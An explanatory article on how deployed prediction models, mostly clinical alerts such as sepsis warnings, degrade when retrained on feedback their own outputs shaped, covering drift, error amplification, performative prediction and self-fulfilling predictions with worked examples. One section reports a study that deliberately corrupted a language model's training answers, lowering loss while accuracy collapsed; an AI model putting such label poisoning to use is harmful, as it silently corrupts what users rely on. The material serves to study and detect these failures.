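# Detecting degradation in AI models retrained on user feedback

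## How a deployed model learns from its users

Retraining on user feedback means updating a deployed AI model with data that its users produce. For example, doctors overrule alerts, readers rate a chatbot's replies, programmers keep or delete suggested code, and borrowers repay or default. The developer then trains the next version of the model on records of these actions. This creates a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs influence the data that its developer uses to train or judge the next version. The loop can improve the model, but it can also cause degradation, a decline in how well the model does its real task, whether or not the recorded metrics show it.

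### One turn of the cycle

A hospital might use a model to warn of sepsis, a deadly but treatable reaction to infection. The model estimates the probability of sepsis from a patient's pulse, temperature and laboratory results. When that probability passes a threshold, say 0.5, an alert appears on a nurse's screen. The nurse examines the patient and either calls a doctor or dismisses the alert. The doctor may order a blood culture and start antibiotics. After the patient goes home, a clerk enters the final diagnoses.

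The hospital's database now holds the inputs, the prediction and the recorded label, which is the answer stored as correct and may differ from the truth. Some systems instead store a reward, a score that the model is trained to increase. After some months, the developer trains a new version on these records, tests it on records kept out of training, and releases it if it does well enough. The new version flags somewhat different patients for nurses to examine, which changes the next batch of labels.

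The pace varies widely. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has run the whole cycle in about five hours. Hospitals are far slower. Davis, Walsh and Matheny noted in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) that most healthcare models stay static between occasional updates.

The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, defines a locked model in its glossary of AI terms as one that always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive model is repeatedly retrained on data collected after its release, so the same patient data might trigger an alert in June but not in July. In practice the two overlap, because a company that releases a new locked version every spring, trained on users' reactions to the previous one, still has a slow feedback loop.

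### What the users' reactions record

Explicit corrections provide the most information per click. A doctor who marks an alert "not sepsis" has given an expert judgement on a particular patient. But when the model fails to flag a patient who has sepsis, there is no alert to correct, so the corrections will include many false alarms and few missed cases.

Ratings measure whether the user found the output helpful, not whether it was correct. A correct alert that arrives ten minutes after the doctor has started antibiotics deserves a poor rating for usefulness. Ratings also depend on who gives them. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, describes a survey in which 180 nurses and 107 other clinicians judged 362 alerts from a sepsis warning system. Thirty percent of the nurses reported that an alert had prompted a change in care, compared with 9% of the other clinicians.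 The same system would therefore appear about three times as useful if its reward were based on the nurses' answers rather than the other clinicians'.

Behaviour is easier to collect than explicit feedback, because users don't have to fill in anything. The software logs whether a nurse opened an alert or a writer kept a suggested sentence, but it can't log the reason. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that in 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a widely used sepsis model made by the records company Epic. The article attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's failures. A developer who recorded every unacknowledged alert as a false alarm would have labelled 87% of the alerts as errors, including any that were correct.

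The same article shows that users' behaviour also affected the model through its inputs. The Epic model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when the evaluators restricted it to data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent predictive ability came from what already worried clinicians had added to the record.

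Later outcomes, such as a discharge diagnosis, a death or a return to hospital, come closest to what the hospital cares about. But they arrive late and are available only if someone records them. Davis and colleagues warn that their count of readmissions misses patients who went to a different hospital. A successful alert also changes the outcome it predicted. If early antibiotics prevent sepsis, the database shows a patient with alarming readings and no sepsis. Davis and colleagues point out that retraining on such records may remove a useful signal from the model.

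### Metrics, worked on eight patients

The eight patients below are invented. Patient D had sepsis, but no alert fired, and nobody took a blood culture or recorded the sepsis in the chart.

| Patient | Predicted probability | Alert | True answer | Recorded label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | yes | sepsis | sepsis |
| B | 0.70 | yes | none | none |
| C | 0.60 | yes | sepsis | sepsis |
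| D | 0.30 | no | sepsis | none |
| E | 0.20 | no | none | none |
| F | 0.15 | no | none | none |
| G | 0.10 | no | none | none |
| H | 0.05 | no | none | none |

The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the model marks as positive. Five patients had no sepsis and one of them, B, set off an alert, so the rate is 1/5, or 20%.

AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Three patients with sepsis (A, C and D) and five without make 15 pairs. The model scores A above all five patients without sepsis, and C and D above all of them except B, so it gets 13 of the 15 pairs right. Its AUC is 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

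Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The eight probabilities add up to 3.0, and three patients had sepsis, so on the whole the model is well calibrated. AUC does not measure calibration. Halving every probability in the table would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but the model would then predict 1.5 cases when there were three.

Two metrics measure errors in the predicted probabilities. Expected calibration error groups the predictions into bands by probability and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed rate in each band, weighting each band by its number of predictions. With one band above 0.5 and one below, the error in the table is 0.05. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for sepsis, 0 for none), which is 0.15 here. Lower is better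 for both.

The hospital has only the recorded labels, which are missing one sepsis diagnosis. Recalculating the metrics with these labels makes the model look better on most of them because of that one omission. The false positive rate improves to 1/6, the AUC rises to 11/12 (0.92), and the share of sepsis cases that the model caught rises from two in three to two in two. Only calibration looks worse, because the model predicted three cases and only two were recorded. A developer who lowered the probabilities to correct this would move them away from the truth.

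### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. Write X for the inputs, Y for the outcome, and P(Y|X) for the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, separate three kinds:

- Covariate drift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. The hospital's patients get younger, but a patient with given readings is as likely to have sepsis as before.
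- Label drift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. An outbreak makes a disease more common, though the people who have it look the same to the model.
- Concept drift: P(Y|X) changes. A new clinical guideline attaches a different diagnosis to the same readings.

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. In one of its examples, the recall rate of an AI system for breast screening, the share of women called back for more tests, tripled after a software update to the mammography machine. The update changed the images, although neither the AI model nor the women had changed. This is covariate drift, a change in the model's inputs. A drift test that compares inputs from two periods could detect the effect of that update, but it would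 miss a new definition of sepsis, which doesn't change the inputs.

Rotalinti and colleagues also count a changed alert threshold as concept drift. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, since moving a threshold changes neither the patients nor their diagnoses. It seems cleaner to call it a change to the model.

### Why developers retrain at all

Leaving a model alone avoids unreliable feedback, but the model can go stale. A model trained before 2020, for example, was trained without any data on COVID-19. *AI Gone Astray* (2022), the technical supplement to an investigation by the news site STAT, used public hospital records to build replicas of commercial sepsis models. Only some of the replicas declined. The worst, a neural network using Epic's inputs, fell from an AUC of 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, which is close to guessing.

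The best recent evidence on how much retraining helps comes from a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) replayed 409,307 emergency visits between 2018 and 2024 in order. The model predicted whether a child would be admitted, based on what the triage nurse knew on arrival. The study tested it over five simulated years on ten schedules, from weekly retraining to none.

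Averaged over the five years, the Brier score was 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 with none, and the expected calibration error was 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 with none. Predicting the hospital's average admission rate of 20% for every child would give a Brier score of about 0.161, so the unretrained model lost roughly a fifth of the weekly model's advantage over that naive forecast.

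The unretrained model also got worse over time, which the averages don't show. Between 2019 and 2024 its AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.799, a drop that might seem small. Over the same period its daily bed error, the gap between predicted and actual admissions, rose from 2.7 beds to 10.6, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day. The model could still distinguish sicker children from healthier ones, but it increasingly underestimated how many would need a bed. With weekly retraining, the bed error in 2024 was 1.8.

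Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly retraining (2.7 beds against 2.6 over the five years) and used a quarter of the computing. Williams and colleagues call monthly retraining non-inferior because they found no significant difference, which is weaker evidence than showing that any loss is small.

A second simulation had similar results. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on visits to a mixed adult and child emergency department in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on visits from the next six years. Without retraining, the model's AUC averaged a good 0.875, but its predictions were off by 7.4 beds a day. Retraining every six months cut this error to 4.0 beds a day and slowed the degradation, but the retrained models' bed error still rose over the years.

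Both studies replayed old data and no clinician saw a prediction, so the model could not have influenced the recorded admissions. The studies are good evidence for retraining on fresh, independent labels, but they don't show how much a hospital would gain from retraining on labels influenced by its own alerts.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) report an older and much broader result in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They trained four standard types of model on a year of data from each of 32 datasets, then compared each model's error at later dates with its error when new. Quality declined in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs. They had picked datasets without abrupt changes, but one neural network still became wildly inaccurate after a good first year. A simple linear model stayed accurate on the same data, so drift in the data alone does not determine whether a model will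 fail.

The 91% figure comes from simulated deployments in which every task was a numerical forecast, and 26 of the 32 datasets covered flight delays at airports or share prices. The paper gives no threshold for how much worse a model had to get to count as degraded. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) warns against reading the figure as the share of pathology tools that will decline.

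Some models perform well for years without retraining. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong's public hospitals, tested models on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the one trained on 2017 data. This is only partly reassuring, because AUC is also the measure that changed least in Perth.

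Retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, which Guan and colleagues describe as a model getting worse at old cases, especially rare diseases, after it is updated on new ones. Davis and colleagues note that retraining sometimes does no better than recalibration, which keeps the old model and adjusts its probabilities.

### When the numbers fall

Suppose the sepsis alert's figures get worse one month. Either the world changed, or the model changed, or the measurement changed.

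Davis and colleagues reported a clear case of the first at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where a model flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. In the model's first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021, that number jumped to 136. The hospital had begun applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and the number for the original group was only 22.

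Changes to a model can be harder to spot when the user doesn't control it. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which researchers gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, the same radiology exam questions some months apart, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of the difference may be random, since language models can answer the same question differently on the same day, and the figure alone doesn't show how much, if any, came from an update.

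*A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports a precision-recall AUC, a score that depends on how common positive cases are, of 0.881 over the first month of testing and 0.777 over the full year. This drop overstates the model's decline, because the share of claims denied had fallen from 45% to 33%, which lowers the score even for an equally good model. The ordinary AUC fell by only 0.035. A hospital that adopts a new definition of sepsis can cause a similar apparent decline overnight.

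Yousef and colleagues want laboratories to find the cause before they retrain, because different causes need different remedies. Retraining may well help if patients have changed. If a new release caused the problem, the old version may be the better choice, and if the labels are wrong, retraining teaches the model those errors. A working sepsis alert can itself make the cause harder to identify. Rotalinti and colleagues observe that the treatment it prompts may alter the patients' physiology, the tests that doctors order and the link between readings and diagnosis, all at once.

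## Model errors that return as training labels

If a model's wrong outputs are recorded as right answers and a developer retrains the model on those records, the next version learns the mistakes as facts. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) call the resulting decline error amplification in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*.

A false sepsis alert can become a training label when a busy doctor accepts it and writes "sepsis" in the chart, or when the software treats an alert as confirmed because nobody dismissed it. The hospital's response can also make a wrong prediction come true. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. The doctors trust it and switch to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without treating the disease,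 and the patient dies. The label "died" is accurate, so the prediction counts as correct, even though the patient might have lived.

### A worked example

Suppose a model screens 1,000 cases, of which 100 are truly positive. It flags 80 of them, misses 20 and wrongly flags 90 others. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, is 80 out of 170, or 47%.

Suppose the database records every flag as positive. All 170 flags look right, so measured precision is 100%. If the 20 missed cases are found later, the next training set will contain 190 positives, nearly half of them wrong. A new version well calibrated to these labels will predict almost twice as many positives as there really are.

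If reviewers correct half of the false flags, 45 wrong labels remain and the training set holds 145 positives:

| | Truth | Every flag recorded as positive | Half the false flags corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positives | 100 | 190 | 145 |
| Precision | 47% | 100% | 74% |
| Share of positives found | 80% | 89% | 86% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Wrong labels among the positives | none | 47% | 31% |

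Even with half the errors corrected, measured precision is more than 1.5 times true precision, and nearly a third of the positive labels are wrong.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Whether reviewers would correct half of the false flags depends a lot on the kind of error. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. The workers caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of numbers copied from the wrong cell, but 31% of errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions count. No worker did the task without the suggested figures, so the 31% may reflect the difficulty of the question as much as the influence of the AI. Either way,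 most of the errors involving those rules would have gone into a training set as confirmed.

Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy was no worse than that of the other workers (68% against 66%). The requirement is still harmful in a feedback loop, because workers confirm more of the model's errors. Workers who liked AI missed more errors than sceptical ones did, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference.

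Radiology studies come closer to measuring the AI's influence, because they compare the same readers with and without it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans both ways. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both ways. These percentages are based on just 30 readings per group.

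The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave less protection. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

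*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a much smaller effect. Wrong feedback lowered readers' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. These readers answered before seeing the AI's answer, which may have made them harder to sway.

A radiologist can also label a case correctly but let the AI's error change the treatment. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists sometimes saw a wrong estimate of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they put in the correct diagnostic category, they still changed the patient's management to match the wrong estimate. Checking the diagnostic labels would not have revealed that the model's error had changed the patient's care and possibly the later outcome.

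Grading a model against labels that it helped people choose can inflate its scores. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled texts on subjective questions, some with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions gave labels closer to the model's. When the researchers graded the model against the assisted labels instead of unassisted ones, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positives found, rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels, a large increase on a scale from 0 to 1.

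Reviewers don't always accept what an AI suggests. In a video-labelling study, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people accepted only 24% of the AI's suggested segments unchanged and relabelled about half. The paper warns that they may still have relied on the AI's structure instead of building their own. Clinicians also seem to edit actively, at least when reviewing prose. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots used few AI-drafted replies to patients, and nearly all the drafts needed edits before sending. Treating an unedited draft as approved would therefore do limited harm in that setting.

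For most labelling systems, nobody knows how often reviewers confirm the model's errors. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a system for labelling signs of diabetic eye disease in which experts always start from boxes drawn by the AI. The paper does not measure how often they confirm a wrong box, leaving that to future work.

### The mathematics of repeated retraining

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes the general form of this kind of loop. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank may charge a high interest rate to a borrower its model rates as risky, and the high rate makes default more likely.

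Write θ for the model's parameters, Z for a case (its inputs and outcome), and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using the model with those parameters. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a case. Repeated retraining is then

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

Each round of retraining selects the model with the lowest average loss on data that the current model helped to produce. In ordinary machine learning, the data distribution would stay the same whichever model was in use.

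A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, with a constant β that limits how fast its gradient changes. It must also be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least γ. Finally, when the model's parameters move by some distance, the data distribution must move by at most ε times that distance, where ε < γ/β. Each retraining then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so a ratio of 0.5 at least halves the distance each time.

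When the data react more strongly, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower, much as a forecast of heavy traffic can lead drivers to avoid the road. Retraining gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the guarantee no longer holds if any one of the three conditions fails. Deep neural networks generally fail the convexity condition, so the theorem can at best guide intuition about them.

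Even a loop that settles can settle on a bad model. In the paper's coin example, the model's prediction changes the coin's bias. With numbers that satisfy the paper's assumptions (μ = ε = 0.2), one kind of coin would land heads 70% of the time if the prediction had no effect. The stable model predicts 75%, and when it is in use, heads comes up 75% of the time. The prediction is perfectly calibrated, but the model itself caused 5 of those percentage points. A model that predicts 83% has slightly lower squared error, because it pushes the coin further towards heads and so makes the result easier to predict.

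The gap between the stable model and the best one is small when the data react weakly to the model, and Perdomo and colleagues bound it. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where retraining converges to a unique stable model with the highest loss of any available model.

Corrupted labels can also cause a simpler failure. If every flag in the 1,000-case example became a positive label and the developer trained only on new records, a model that flagged all 1,000 cases would produce 1,000 positive labels. Retraining would return the same model, with no measured error although its true precision was 10%.

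### Simulated feedback in intensive care

In their 2020 paper, Adam and colleagues tested the loop on real records of 31,269 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital database covering 1996 to 2019. The model predicted death from 47 features, mostly vital signs and laboratory results. About 10% of the patients died.

The simulation fed the model one batch of patients at a time. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, the simulation changed the recorded label to death. When the model missed a death, the label stayed the same, on the reasoning that the patient would receive treatment and die anyway. The simulation then updated the model on the altered labels. The researchers initially set the alert threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.2, then readjusted it after every update to keep that rate across all the data so far. They tested the model on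 separate patients whose labels they had not changed.

In the main experiment, which used logistic regression (a simple linear model) on records in shuffled order, the AUC stayed stable over 50 updates while the false positive rate kept rising. The model's dividing line between predicted deaths and survivals had moved towards healthier patients, but the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, and AUC depends only on that order. Readjusting the threshold didn't solve the problem, because survivors the model had wrongly flagged were now labelled as deaths and no longer counted as false positives. Leaving the threshold unchanged made the problem worse.

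The paper therefore recommends using the false positive rate rather than AUC to detect a feedback loop, but this only works with clean labels. In the worked example above, the measured false positive rate was zero.

AUC doesn't always stay stable either. The researchers also replayed the records year by year with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. A forest trained on data up to 1997 and never updated had a lower AUC than one updated every year on clean labels. But it had a higher AUC than one updated every year on corrupted labels, so with feedback this bad, the hospital would have done better to keep the old model.

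At the start, the model had a false positive rate of 0.2 and 90% of patients survived, so it wrongly predicted death for 18% of all patients, while only 10% died. Wrong death labels could therefore outnumber correct ones from the first batch.

The update method made a large difference. The false positive rate rose fastest when each update was a single small adjustment based only on the newest batch, and most slowly when updates used all the data, including the original training set. Retraining on only the past year's data was among the worst options. Earlier research on the same hospital's data had found it best because it adapts quickly when record-keeping changes, but that research used clean labels.

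The false positive rate also grew more slowly when the simulated clinician followed the model between 50% and 90% of the time, and otherwise relied on their own judgement, than when they trusted it blindly. The clinicians' own false positive rate mattered much less. The researchers then let trust fall as the model's false positive rate rose. This helped with XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, but failed with the random forest. The simulation calculated trust from the model's errors on the original training patients, and the forest's rising threshold reduced those errors, so trust went up.

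The paper suggests detecting a loop by checking whether the share of recorded positives that the model flagged jumps after release. In the worked example, it would rise from 80% to 89%. An easier mix of patients could cause the same jump, so a jump is only a reason to investigate.

The paper also reports tests of removing suspect records before each update. The simplest method, which discards every new case the model had flagged, worked best and came close to an ideal method that removed exactly the mislabelled cases. Discarding a random selection of the excess positives was nearly as good, and discarding the positives with the lowest predicted probability did worst of the three. Hospitals should be careful about adopting the simplest method because it also discards every correct alert, leaving only the cases the model missed as new positives to learn from. It also improved AUC on this dataset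 even without a feedback loop, which suggests that some of the benefit was specific to that dataset.

### Thresholds, model size and update schedules

The 2022 paper by Adam and colleagues examines what a developer can do about this problem. It adds two standard datasets, on income and credit risk, and tests neural networks of different sizes. It is also a simulation and mostly assumes a worst case in which every false positive becomes a positive label, as if the model made its decisions alone. The 2020 paper makes the same assumption except in its experiments on trust. The simulated doctors in both papers never overturn a false alarm by ordering another test.

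Developers often pick the alert threshold with the best F1 score at release. On the intensive-care data, this gave a false positive rate of 0.19. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 0.09, had a slightly lower F1 score at first but produced a better model on average after a few years of updates. Adam and colleagues advise developers to simulate several rounds of updates before choosing a threshold. No single false positive rate is safe everywhere, because the number of corrupted labels also depends on the share of cases that are negative. A rate of 1% corrupts almost 1% of all labels if 99% of cases are negative, but only one label in 10,000 if 1% are.

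One experiment relaxed the worst-case assumption that every model error becomes a label. A model with a false positive rate of 0.2, half of whose errors never became labels, declined less than a model with a rate of 0.1 whose errors all did, even though both produced about the same number of wrong labels at first. This is probably because the simulation removed errors at random, whereas a stricter threshold removes only the borderline ones. Real reviewers probably help less than random removal does. Beck's workers caught most of the typos but missed most of the conceptual errors, so the mistakes that survived review were of a consistent kind that a model could learn.

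At a starting false positive rate of 0.1, model size made no clear difference. At 0.2, networks with several layers declined much faster than logistic regression, although the largest network performed better when the labels were clean. A large network can fit the wrong labels closely. Dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques that limit how closely a network fits its training data, reduced the decline substantially.

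When the developer kept all the old data, many small updates ended up no worse than a few large ones. But with a sliding window, which drops the oldest records as new ones arrive, frequent updates did more damage. Keeping the old data helps because it lowers the share of wrong labels. Suppose a hospital starts with 1,000 clean records and adds 2,000 more, of which 1,800 are truly negative. If the false positive rate stays at 0.2, 360 of the new labels are wrong. That is 12% of all 3,000 records, but 18% of the 2,000 left if the hospital has dropped the original 1,000.

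Methods for finding wrong labels mostly failed. Adam and colleagues tried two that score each record by whether including it helps or hurts the model on clean data, and a third that flags positives with low predicted probabilities. On the income data, all three found randomly flipped labels better than chance, but they were worse at finding labels flipped by the model's errors. On the credit data, none beat chance at finding the model's errors. This makes sense because a random error tends to look out of place among similar cases, while the model's false positives are by definition cases that resemble positives.

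Some methods helped without identifying individual errors. Discarding all flagged cases again worked best. A method that gives less weight to records that conflict with a clean validation set was second best, but it did worse than ordinary retraining when there was no feedback problem. The paper's recommendation is a statistical correction that takes little computation and uses the known false positive rate to stop the model from becoming too certain about positive labels. It helped more on the intensive-care data than on the income data.

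There is much less evidence from deployed systems. Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Malik of the house price estimates on the property website Zillow, which found that the model amplified pricing errors and that its overestimates inflated prices. A hospital could look for a similar effect by having doctors record their opinion before and after they see the prediction. Adam and colleagues think this is practical only for a small random share of patients.

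### Falling loss, falling accuracy

A developer watching the training process may not notice that a model is learning wrong answers. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on school mathematics problems. For questions about percentages, ratios and fractions, they replaced the correct answer with 1.25 times its value. The training loss fell from 0.237 to 0.007, which normally indicates success, but accuracy fell from 67% to 6% on those questions and from 77% to about 70% on others.

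In a second version with feedback, the model first trained briefly on wrong answers, which cut its accuracy to 31%. Its own answers then helped determine which questions kept their wrong solutions in the next training set. Accuracy dropped further, to 13%, while the loss kept falling.

Zhang and colleagues also give a short proof that training can converge normally but to the wrong value. If a constant bias b enters every update, training settles where the gradient of the true loss equals −b instead of zero. For example, a true loss of (θ − 3)²/2 is lowest at θ = 3, but with b = −1 training settles at θ = 4.

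The researchers introduced the errors in these experiments deliberately, so the results don't show how often such a decline happens by itself. One of their image experiments is closer to ordinary retraining, and its results are more reassuring. After each pass through the training images, they replaced the labels of the 7.5% the model was least sure about with the model's best guess. After 50 passes they had relabelled 70% of the images, yet accuracy on cars, the class they were tracking, still averaged 92%. Presumably many of the guesses were right. Training a model on its own outputs is much less dangerous when the model is usually correct and its mistakes aren't all in the same direction.

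Once an error is established, more data may not correct it. In a simulated search for the best of many candidate designs, the model ranked one region above a better one. Adding ten accurate observations from random places corrected the ranking in none of 19 runs, while adding five from around the better region corrected it in all 19. The researchers knew where the error was, but a developer usually doesn't.

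### Predictions that make themselves true

In principle, a careful doctor could have found the true answer for the wrong labels discussed so far. Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to deal with because the record is accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that rations palliative radiotherapy for patients with advanced cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth and treats only the patients with the best prospects, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the people it was helping.

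Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours, and at first everyone gets radiotherapy. Sixty of the first group and 50 of the second survive six months. The model ranks the first group above the second, which gives it an AUC of 0.55. After the change, the first group does as well as before, but only 30 of the second group survive. The AUC rises to 0.65, so the model appears to have improved even though 20 more patients have died.

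van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen whether the model's original AUC was good or bad. In their numerical experiments, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without any extreme assumptions about the treatment. The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

A calibration check would give a warning in this example, at least at first, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% now survive. The paper proves more generally that, in its setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its release has made no difference to outcomes. It either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect.

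The paper covers a single release with no retraining. Retraining would remove the warning. The developer would see that the model overestimated survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and fit a new version that predicts 30% survival. The hospital would keep withholding radiotherapy from these patients, 30% of them would survive, and the new model would be well calibrated. In Perdomo's terms, it would be performatively stable. Correcting the labels would not help, because every label is right. The data don't show how these patients would now fare with radiotherapy, so van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to a random subset of caregivers.

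### Models trained on their own text

Language models can also learn from their own mistakes when text they wrote ends up in their successors' training data. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. A model produces rare words, facts and styles less reliably than common ones, so each generation's text contains fewer of them, and a successor trained only on that text has fewer examples to learn from. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this loss of variety from a persistent bias in the training signal, though both can come from reusing a model's outputs.

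Keeping the original human-written text in the training set limits the damage because every new version can still learn the rare material. Keeping old records had a similar benefit in Adam's simulations, where clean labels diluted the wrong ones. In both cases, the protection weakens if the developer discards the original data to save storage or keep the model up to date.

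## Outcomes that the model's own use changes or hides

Correct predictions can also spoil the training data. When an alert leads doctors to prevent the event it predicted, the hospital's records look the same as they would after a false alarm. In other cases the decision hides the outcome. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### How a successful alert becomes a false alarm

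Suppose 100 patients have the same worrying pattern of readings, and 60 of them would go into septic shock without early treatment.

1. The model correctly gives each patient a 60% risk. That is above the alert threshold of 50%, so all 100 set off an alert.
2. Doctors treat them early and prevent half of the cases of shock.
3. The database shows 30 cases of shock and 70 apparent false alarms. Thirty of those 70 are patients whom the alert helped to save.
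4. The developer retrains the model on these records. The new version gives the same readings a 30% risk and raises no alert.
5. The next 100 patients with these readings get no early treatment, and 60 go into shock.

A self-defeating prediction like this one leads to too few alerts and makes the old model's measured precision 30% instead of 60%. Error amplification, by contrast, leads to too many alerts and inflates measured precision.

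The AUC also falls. If the example includes another 100 patients with calmer readings, 10 of whom go into shock, the model's AUC is 0.77 without early treatment. With early treatment, it drops to 0.66, although 30 fewer patients go into shock. In van Amsterdam's radiotherapy example, the AUC rose while more patients died.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation of this effect with a published hospital model. The simulation added treatments for patients the model had flagged, some of which prevented the bad outcome. The measured AUC fell sharply as treatment became more frequent and more effective, even though the model had not changed. A hospital that mistook this fall for degradation might retrain or abandon a model that was working.

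Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that models prompting the most successful treatments may look the least accurate, because the treatments prevent the outcomes the models predicted. They suggest measuring how often clinicians follow the model's advice. If clinicians usually follow it, poor measured accuracy may be a sign of success.

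Retraining on self-fulfilling predictions makes a model overestimate the danger to patients who went untreated, while retraining on self-defeating ones makes it underestimate the danger to patients who were treated. One hospital could easily have both problems, since doctors may respond to a high risk score by treating some patients and withholding treatment from others.

### Why replacing a score biases its successor

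Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, explain the problem in causal terms. Write X for what the model knows about a patient and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if it is bad. The first score, ρ₀(X), comes from records that predate any score, so it estimates

E[Y | X],

the patient's risk under ordinary care. Once doctors can see the score, X affects Y in two ways: through the illness itself, and through what doctors do when they see the score. A second score trained on the new records estimates

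E[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))],

where "do" means that someone calculated the old score and gave it to people who could act on it. This is the patient's risk while the old score is in use. But the developer then replaces the old score with the new one, so the new predictions no longer describe the conditions that patients face.

Liley and colleagues compare this to flu vaccination. A high estimated risk of flu leads to mass vaccination, flu becomes rarer, and people who reassess the risk conclude that vaccination is unnecessary. Liley and colleagues also describe a score that correctly identifies a drug as a cause of emergency admissions. Doctors see the score and take patients off the drug. If the developer trains the next score on each patient's prescriptions from before doctors stopped the drug and admissions from afterward, the drug will look safer than it is.

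Repeated replacement gives a simple recursion:

ρₑ = h(ρₑ₋₁).

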